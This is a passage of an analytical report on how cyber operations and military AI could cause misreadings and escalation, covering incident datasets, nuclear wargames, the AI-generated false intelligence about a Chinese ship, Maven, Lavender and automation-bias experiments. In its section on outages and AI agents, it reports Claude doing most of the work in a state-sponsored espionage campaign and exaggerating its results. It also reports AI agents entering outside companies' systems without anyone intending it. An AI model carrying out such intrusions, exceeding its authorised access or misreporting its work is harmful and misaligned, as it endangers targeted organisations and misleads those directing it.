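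But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see those strikes as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. Acton is most concerned about a major war between two nuclear powers, and there have been hardly any of those. Acton also accepts that uncertainty about who was responsible might make a government respond less forcefully. The danger is plausible, but the argument gives no good way to estimate its probability.

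### What incident counts can show

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a dataset of 433 cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. (A 2023 journal article by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*, gives 429.) Espionage accounts for 61% of the incidents, simple disruption for 28% and more serious damage for about 11%. No incident scored above six on a scale from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass deaths.

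States have occasionally used force against hackers. An American drone strike killed an Islamic State hacker in 2015, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using. In both cases the two sides were already fighting, and neither strike led to a wider war.

This record is good evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate in ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence about misreadings. The severity scale measures the harm an incident caused, not how the victim responded. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) criticises existing research for often using such measures instead of measuring escalation. The dataset also relies on public sources, so it would miss a case where a government found an intruder in its nuclear network and quietly put its forces on alert.

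A more basic problem is that the dataset classifies incidents by what investigators eventually concluded, not by what officials believed at first. It excludes incidents caused by criminals and hackers acting without a state, so Solar Sunrise would not qualify even if the data went back to 1998. An outage that officials briefly mistook for an attack would not appear either.

As with NORAD's routine conferences, the large number of incidents can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Most of these incidents were spying, and few are likely to have involved nuclear systems during a severe crisis.

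### What players did in cyber wargames

In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can offer leaders a way out of escalation by letting them respond without military force.

The largest test involving nuclear weapons is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a game in which 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In one scenario, a rival took over a disputed region. In another, the rival invaded the players' country and prepared its own nuclear forces. The researchers varied what each team knew about cyber weapons that could temporarily prevent a country from launching its nuclear weapons.

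| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the milder scenario | Nuclear use in the severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon against the rival's nuclear command network | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon, but also a weakness in its own network | 38% | 11% |
| Only a weakness in its own network | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario, and only teams with a cyber weapon used them in the severe one. The opposite would happen if fear of being hacked drove countries to strike first. Players who knew their own network was vulnerable often said it made them more cautious, partly because they weren't sure their nuclear weapons would work. Players' confidence in their own cyber weapon seemed more dangerous than knowing they were vulnerable.

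However, some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating launches or letting lower-level commanders order them. One team authorised those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command network, even if no nuclear weapon had been used. Under such orders, a commander who mistook an ordinary outage for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

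The game could not test how often people would make that mistake, because the researchers told players whether their network had a weakness and whether the rival could exploit it. Players therefore didn't have to work out whether a strange signal came from a fault, spying or an attack. The teams also faced no live opponent. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21% figure represents only about six teams. The players included military, government and technical professionals, but they knew no one would die as a result of their decisions.

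Schneider's March 2026 article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the risks depend on how a country builds its networks. Separating nuclear systems from conventional ones would reduce accidental confusion. But if the nuclear network still relied on a few central hubs, an attacker could be more certain of disabling it, which would make a deliberate attack more tempting. A separate network with many small hubs and alternative routes would be the most resilient, but also the least efficient and most expensive. These hypotheses come from network theory, not experiments.

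### Outages and AI agents

From 11 to 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to fix software flaws that AI had found.

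A week of failures at a bank, a spy agency and an aviation regulator might look roughly like the start of a large cyberattack. The lack of evidence for an attack doesn't completely rule one out, but ordinary faults are a much better explanation. AI could make such confusion more common. If a crisis led organisations to rush to install security updates, some of the updates would probably cause outages just when officials most expected an attack.

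AI also makes it harder to infer a government's intentions from a real intrusion. When skilled people had to carry out every step, an intrusion into a military network usually meant that someone had chosen to enter it, though, as Solar Sunrise showed, that person might not work for a government.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, disclosed a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. People had still chosen the targets, so the campaign revealed something about their intentions. But if an AI agent makes most of the smaller decisions, defenders can't assume that a person chose every system it enters. An agent sent to steal documents might enter a control system without being told to, and its victims could mistake the intrusion for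 preparation for sabotage. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, which could have misled the attackers too.

During tests in 2026, AI agents from several American companies entered outside companies' systems without any government intending it. In a crisis, a foreign government might correctly trace such an agent to an American company but wrongly conclude that Washington had ordered the intrusion. An American denial would be true, but it would sound much like a false one. India had a similar problem in 2022, when it had to convince Pakistan that it had launched a missile by accident.

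The developer's records could help correct the mistake, if the company shared them quickly and the other government believed they were genuine. Defenders could also watch what the intruder did next. Repeated attempts to return to the same military system would normally be better evidence of a deliberate operation than a single entry, but an AI agent might keep trying because it had not finished its task.

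## AI errors reported from the wars in Gaza and Iran

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. This is the clearest public case of a language model's mistake leading to military preparations against a nuclear-armed state. A strike on an Iranian school and an Israeli list of suspected militants did far more harm, but how much AI contributed to either is harder to establish.

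### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported the episode on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed people who knew about it. According to Schuler's summary of the article, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included the nuclear components. The analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, again with AI's help.

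In the CNN paragraphs reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped write it and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

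Each step made the mistake harder to notice. Because the conclusion drew on both public records and intercepts, it could look as if two kinds of source had confirmed it, when a single chatbot had connected them. The second use of AI then gave the conclusion the same layout as any other intelligence report. Retired general Jack Shanahan warned in 2025 that AI text could enter assessments unlabeled, and that apparently happened in this case.

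Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right for the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the commanders less well because, according to CNN, they did not at first know that AI was involved. They trusted a report from a colleague, much as the captain of the Vincennes trusted his crew. Teaching them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had also told them that it had been used.

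Distance may have made the report harder to check. Three US senators later said that Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed it, but the ship was in the Middle East, where a different command runs operations. The people planning the boarding may therefore not have known the analyst or had an easy way to ask where the conclusion came from.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and there is no public information about which model the analyst used or how the question was worded. Later accounts often call the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made something up. CNN wrote that it "inaccurately identified" the material, which could also mean that it misread an entry for ordinary industrial equipment that also has nuclear uses, or mixed up the records of two ships. Checking every claim against the source documents would probably expose an invention or a mix-up.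 It would help less with ambiguous equipment, because the entry would be there and only a specialist could judge what it meant. American analysts had that problem with Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002.

It is also unclear why officials looked again. If a routine check requires someone to trace the evidence before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though late. It would be much more worrying if officials looked again only because one person happened to be suspicious, since the next false report might then get through. The four interviews are consistent with both explanations.

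### Official responses

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Militaries are normally silent about secret operations, so their silence is only slight evidence that the story is true.

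Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the leading Democrats on the committees for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, then asked for investigations. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that they wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the ship case and the school strike. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. Their letter cites public reports and refers only to a "potential" hallucination, so it does not independently confirm CNN's story. But all three senators can receive secret briefings, and they would have had little reason to send the letter if they had learned the story was wrong.

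Brest (2026), in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*, reported in June that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the aid agency USAID would review the war. None of them appears to have published findings about the ship.

### How close the ship case came to war

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong, judging by an older case. In 1993 the United States alleged that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship, which could not unload for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology, the United States refused, and the quarrel damaged relations for years, but neither side used force.

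An armed boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection. A sailor might have been shot, China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993, and a war was going on nearby. But a merchant crew would have been unlikely to fight, and Chinese leaders would have had days to decide how to respond. The episode still counts as a near miss, though a serious diplomatic crisis was much more likely than a war.

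The Yinhe case also shows that the United States could make almost exactly this mistake about a Chinese ship without a chatbot.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Keating, it killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system. If so, a record about the site had probably once been correct and nobody had updated it. This differs from the error about the ship, which involved invented information.

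The dispute is over the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and manage targets. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that the school was one of 1,000 targets struck that day in an assault that Maven made possible. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on old geographical data. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

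Maven could have contributed to the strike in several ways. It might have only stored and displayed an old record that people entered and chose to act on, in which case a paper file might have led to the same strike. It might have recommended the site or ranked it highly, which would have given the old record apparent support from a machine. Or it might have let staff prepare so many targets so quickly that nobody had time to check this one. Public evidence does not show which of these happened, or whether more than one did.

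The last possibility worries many critics. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that some raised it at a hearing in Washington in September, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify the targets. If a careful check of one target takes an analyst half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or more than 60 analysts for a full eight-hour shift. A military can do that if it prepares the list in advance and has enough analysts. It is much harder if software keeps adding targets during the fighting. Nobody has published how long staff spent checking the school, or whether it was on the list before the war.

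*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who said the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's experience with such weapons is relevant to the general danger but is not evidence about how American staff chose this target.

Outdated data have caused a similar disaster without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. CIA officers had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and used an unsound method to locate it from street addresses. Databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address, although it had moved about three years earlier. A CIA officer tried to raise doubts about the target, without success. Many people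 in China believed the attack was deliberate, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, but the Chinese government did not respond with force.

In Belgrade, the CIA had proposed a single target, and several layers of staff still failed to catch the mistake, so more time for each target would not guarantee a better result. The staff needed a current record of what stood at that address and someone with a reason to look for it.

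In September 2026 Bloomberg reported changes to Maven. Keating describes them as upgrades meant to make the system re-examine its underlying intelligence before it makes recommendations. This suggests that Palantir considered old data a weakness, but it does not prove that Maven caused the strike, because a company might fix such a weakness after a disaster whatever the cause. The change should help when the system already holds newer information, such as a recent satellite image that shows a playground. If every record is old, reviewing them again will only produce the same answer. Staff may also check less themselves once they know that the software has checked.

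### Lavender's 10% error rate

The best-known error rate for military AI comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that the army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The article relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

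According to the officers, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, about two weeks into the war. They judged that it had marked 90% of them correctly, and the army then approved much wider use. After that, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. Keating repeats the article's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp".

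The 10% figure is therefore the share of people on the list whom the army's own staff judged to be wrongly included. The table shows how much the error rate varies with the question asked, assuming that 10% of all 37,000 listings were wrong and that Lavender scored every resident.

| Question | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the people marked were not militants? | 3,700 of 37,000 | 10% |
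| How many of the people who were not militants did it mark? | 3,700 of about 2.27 million | 0.16% |
| How many militants did it fail to mark? | Unknown | Unknown |

The 3,700 people listed by mistake made up one in ten of the people on the list. An army could still truthfully advertise that the system was right about more than 99.8% of people who were not militants. The system's alarms were people's names, but they had the same base-rate problem as missile and border alarms.

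The figure is also less reliable than it looks. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 14% because of sampling error alone. Staff checked whether each person was affiliated with an armed group, which is a looser standard than whether that person fought. If they used the same phone records and intelligence files as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes. The officers described errors involving people who shared a militant's name or had a phone that once belonged to one, and a 20-second check would rarely catch either kind of error.

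The error rate may also have changed after the sample was taken. The officers said that the number of names depended on the army's threshold for calling somebody a militant, and that a looser definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold can't show how accurate the list was at a lower one. The 10% also excludes relatives and neighbours who died when a strike hit the home of someone Lavender had correctly identified.

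The Israeli army rejected the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and that the supposed system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said the database was not a list of people approved for attack, and that army rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts contradict each other on whether software scored people. The officers are more believable on that point, partly because a senior data scientist in Israeli military intelligence had described similar software in a public lecture in 2023. That software compared people with known militants and ranked them, though the speaker stressed that humans made the decisions. The army's statement about its rules could well be accurate, since the officers were complaining about what happened in practice. The 10% figure comes only from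 the officers, and the army has not published the sample or any other error rate.

Lavender is only indirect evidence about flashpoints, because it was used to identify individuals in a war that had already begun. A commander who accepts one wrong name in ten would presumably want a much lower error rate before boarding a Chinese ship. But habits built into a system or learned by its users may carry over from war to a crisis, especially the habit of treating a quick look as a check.

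### Chatbots across the US military

American intelligence agencies adopted chatbots quickly. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that wrote annotated summaries of unclassified public and commercially available information, according to Fortune (2024). The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", who can be insightful but also makes things up. The chatbot in the ship case, two years later, also used classified intercepts, which probably made its answer more impressive. Because the intercepts were classified, fewer people were allowed to check the answer.

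In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, including in planning campaigns and selecting targets. The accompanying memo promised to give leading models to three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

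Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China, and that there is too much raw intelligence for people to read. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in an August speech that AI-assisted intelligence let special forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years earlier (Defense One, 2026). He may be right, but the details are secret, so outsiders find the successes even harder to check than the failures.

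Rules for catching mistakes have not kept up. The Pentagon's principles still require its AI to be traceable and reliable, and make personnel responsible for using proper judgement. But CNN found that organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. The senators objected that the administration had revoked a national security memorandum on AI and that the new strategy treats governance as an obstacle. They also accused the Pentagon of harassing an American AI company that was reluctant to let its products be used in fully autonomous attacks.

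That last dispute has little to do with the ship, because no autonomous weapon was involved. Humans were already approving each step, so a rule requiring human approval for every use of force would have changed nothing.

### Whether analysts would do better without AI

One objection to blaming AI is that intelligence was often wrong before AI existed. The Yinhe incident in 1993 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 closely resemble the ship and school cases, and the 2002 claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction did much more damage than any chatbot has.

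Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who ran the wargames on cyber weapons and nuclear stability, accepts part of this. She told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not explain how uncertain their information was or even ask where it came from. But she thinks that "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", while the analyst sees less of where the data came from.

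This is plausible. An analyst who writes a report by hand has to find each source, and may notice that one is weak or missing. A chatbot can supply a conclusion without that work, and it writes just as fluently when the evidence is thin. But Schneider's claim is an expert judgement, and nobody has measured the effect in real intelligence work. AI could also make sources easier to check if it linked every sentence to a document, as annotated summaries try to do. The Maritime Executive points out that newer models are less likely to invent things, but without knowing which model the analyst used, nobody can say whether a better one would have avoided this mistake.

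The public reports can't settle the question, partly because officers who think their service is adopting AI recklessly have a reason to talk to journalists, while those who think it works well mostly don't. CNN's four sources agree, so something close to their account probably happened. But they may all have learned about it from the same briefing, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be.

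The later articles add very little confirmation because nearly all of them repeat CNN. Some also introduce mistakes. For example, the Jerusalem Post wrote that the analyst discovered AI's role in the report, but CNN reported that other officials did.

These cases also can't establish an error rate, because the total number of AI uses is unknown. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but not how many. If 5,000 analysts each used AI for one report a week, they would produce 260,000 reports a year, and one dangerous error in that year would be a rate of one in 260,000. If only one in a hundred such errors became public, the true rate would be one in 2,600. The ship case is consistent with both rates. Similarly, in the school case, one known mistake among 1,000 targets is a rate of 0.1% only if investigators have examined the other 999 equally closely.

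Even a low error rate for AI would need to be compared with that of analysts working without it. The number of reports also matters. If AI halved the share of reports with a serious error but tripled the number of reports, the total number of serious errors would rise by 50%. Commanders could then be more likely to act on a false report, even though they would be right to trust each one more.

Inspectors general could start by drawing a random sample of old reports, tracing each important claim to its source, and comparing reports written with and without AI. The comparison would be imperfect because analysts may use chatbots mainly for routine work, which would make AI look safer than it is, or mainly when they are rushed, which would make it look more error-prone than it is. A fairer test would give analysts the same invented manifests in an exercise, let a randomly chosen half use a chatbot,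 and count how many in each group wrongly reported nuclear components.

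## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Governments mostly answer worries about military AI by promising that a human will stay in charge. Human control protects against a misreading only if the human notices when the machine is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people notice such errors, first with pilots and more recently with army cadets and people using chatbots.

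### What governments have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The promises differ in scope. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the final step. The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise in 2022, of human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Pakistan wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle of human control, and in 2024 it backed an international document with the same broad wording as the 2022 promise.

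Even the broader promise does not require anyone to know where the information came from. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that leaders must at least know when AI generated an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Shanahan wanted American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

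In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

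The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described a narrower agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

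Either version would have allowed the plan to board a Chinese ship that spring. The incident channel might have helped calm a quarrel after a boarding, but only if American officials had first realised that their own report came from a chatbot's mistake.

### Pilots in flight simulators

Relying too much on a machine can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, they follow the machine's wrong advice even though better information is available.

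In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people notice when a computer misses a problem or gives wrong advice. They had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, which were always right. Some also had a computer that usually warned them of problems and recommended what to do. When the computer failed to mention a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

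Professional pilots did no better in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. The 25 pilots missed about 55% of the failures that the automation did not report. The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message while the other instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although the pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to justify doing so. Two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that the simulator had never shown, much as the Vincennes crew reported a descent that was not in the data.

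These samples were small, and the automation followed fixed rules. But the pilots had the correct information in front of them and knew how to use it, so their errors are more worrying than errors by beginners.

### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to tell whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden.

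In most rounds, a teammate then offered a second opinion. The researchers randomly described this teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested and trained or still in training. They also randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. The participant could keep their first answer or switch.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often if the AI was described as well tested. Knowing about AI had a less straightforward effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into one score and estimated how often people with each score would switch.

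| Background in AI | Estimated chance of switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

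The pattern is plausible, but a person who switched might have been correcting an error, since the advice was randomly right or wrong. The estimate for experts is also uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Most people were poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by taking advice.

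### Cadets and civil servants

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

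| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The second row gives a share of all rounds, but the AI was wrong in only about half of them. The third row, which comes from a statistical model, therefore better shows how often wrong advice misled people. By that measure, cadets were misled less than half as often as the public.

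Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain it, since the public took the test in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although the statistical model adjusts for this. It also adjusts for background in AI, which made no significant difference to the errors. This counts somewhat against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

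Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The paper treats this as a sign of good judgement, which it would be in a real unit if the description were accurate. In the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were relying on a description that was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

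Cadets are also students, and few experiments of this kind have used serving officers. Most earlier military studies surveyed people's opinions of AI, which are a poor guide to whether they would catch its errors.

The evidence on civilian officials is better. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, to compare how people used the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They did not find that people followed the algorithm more. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which an algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually careful. But the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, gave the same result. People may accept advice too readily whoever gives it. In that case, telling a commander that AI wrote a report might not make the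 commander check it.

### People using chatbots

Unlike a one-word aircraft label, a chatbot's answer comes with reasons, which can be persuasive. In a January 2026 study, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident, even after its errors. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results, but their accuracy still varied with whether the chatbot was right.

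Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that the study found people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The results do not fully support that claim, because participants did not know which answers the researchers had corrupted.

On the same figures, a chatbot can still raise average accuracy, which explains why people keep using them. If a chatbot is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is 25p − 15(1 − p) percentage points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise accuracy by 23 points. An intelligence unit could therefore measure a large improvement after adopting a chatbot and still be worse than before at catching the rare false report.

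A chatbot can also mislead by agreeing with its user. In February 2026 Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton published an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the rule the person already had in mind. People who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess found the hidden rule about five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. An analyst who suspects a ship of carrying weapons parts could have the same problem, because asking about the suspicion may bring back mostly supporting material.

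Puzzles are easier to study than intelligence work because they have known answers. But errors may be more likely in intelligence work, since an analyst often has no quick way to discover that an answer is wrong.

### Distrusting a machine that is right

An operator can also reject a true warning, which is tempting when most alarms are false. In the hypothetical border system with one sensor, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 96% of the time but would miss every attack. The South Korean soldier who dismissed two alarms about a man crossing the border in 2021 may have learned from experience that such alarms were usually false.

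In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied how people lose trust in a computer's help. Students looked at photographs of terrain and decided, with a computer's help, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they expected the computer to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it performed better than they did. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust, but also increased trust in computers when that trust was unwarranted.

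The cadet study probably overstates how often people distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to switch after correct advice as "algorithm aversion", and they report it in about 45% of all rounds for both groups, far more often than excessive trust. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so people kept their answer about 90% of the time when the AI was right. Many of them had presumably chosen the right answer already and had no reason to switch. The published counts do not show how many people rejected correct advice that contradicted their answer.

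### Wargames with AI-enabled forces

Wargames put people under more realistic pressure, with opponents who react. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the best-known wargame on this subject. Players representing countries in a future East Asian confrontation commanded forces with many autonomous systems. They changed the systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation.

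This was one game, so it can show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is. Its players also had a different problem from the pilots. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can look at another gauge, but a player whose opponent has just switched its ships to automatic fire has no instrument to check and must guess whether this is a threat, a precaution or preparation for an attack.

Players may also give up human control deliberately. In Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues' game about hacked nuclear networks, some teams automated retaliation within a few hours of play. Governments made their promises about human control in calmer conditions than the game simulated. Schneider's group has also run games about Taiwan with AI-enabled weapons and compared the players with language models.

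### Training, displayed uncertainty and second checks

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend reducing automation bias through training, design and procedures. Experiments support each of these to some extent.

Warning people about automation bias has a limited effect. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that training about it reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because trainees can learn to question an alarm but get no cue to start checking when an alarm is missing. Letting people experience failures may work better. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

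Showing a system's uncertainty can help if the figures are meaningful. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator in icing conditions with a computer that diagnosed where ice was forming, sometimes wrongly. Pilots who saw its confidence rise and fall had fewer stalls caused by ice than pilots who knew only its average reliability. The risk is that people will trust a misleading confidence score, as the cadets probably would have, given their response to the "well tested" label.

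Language models make mistakes harder to catch. Nicholas Clark, a former intelligence officer for US special operations, argues in CTC Sentinel (2025) that they give answers without indicating the level of certainty, which commanders routinely ask analysts for. He would rather teach intelligence staff to reason about probability than have them depend on chatbots. That training would help staff interpret a reliable estimate, but if a chatbot invented a line from a cargo manifest, someone would still have to check the original to find out.

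In the 2000 study, two-person crews made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Both crew members were watching the same automation, so they had little independent information. A second checker should be more useful if they have different information, such as the direct sensor data that SAC's officers had in 1979.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs for doing this with 199 people. One made participants commit to their own decision first, and another made them wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did, but participants liked them least. An armed force that chose its software based on users' preferences could easily end up with a less safe design.

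The aircraft experiments included this safeguard, because everyone had to answer before getting the AI's advice. Wrong advice still misled members of the public about 18% of the time. The rate could well be higher for a military system that labels a track before the operator has looked at it.

### How far a laboratory resembles a crisis

Nobody in these experiments thought that a mistake could start a war. Real operators would probably take more care, and they usually have colleagues, procedures and years of practice. But fear and tiredness make checking harder, and an enemy may be trying to deceive the operators. Participants also had only seconds for each aircraft, so the results apply much better to an air-defence crew than to an analyst who has all afternoon to check a manifest.

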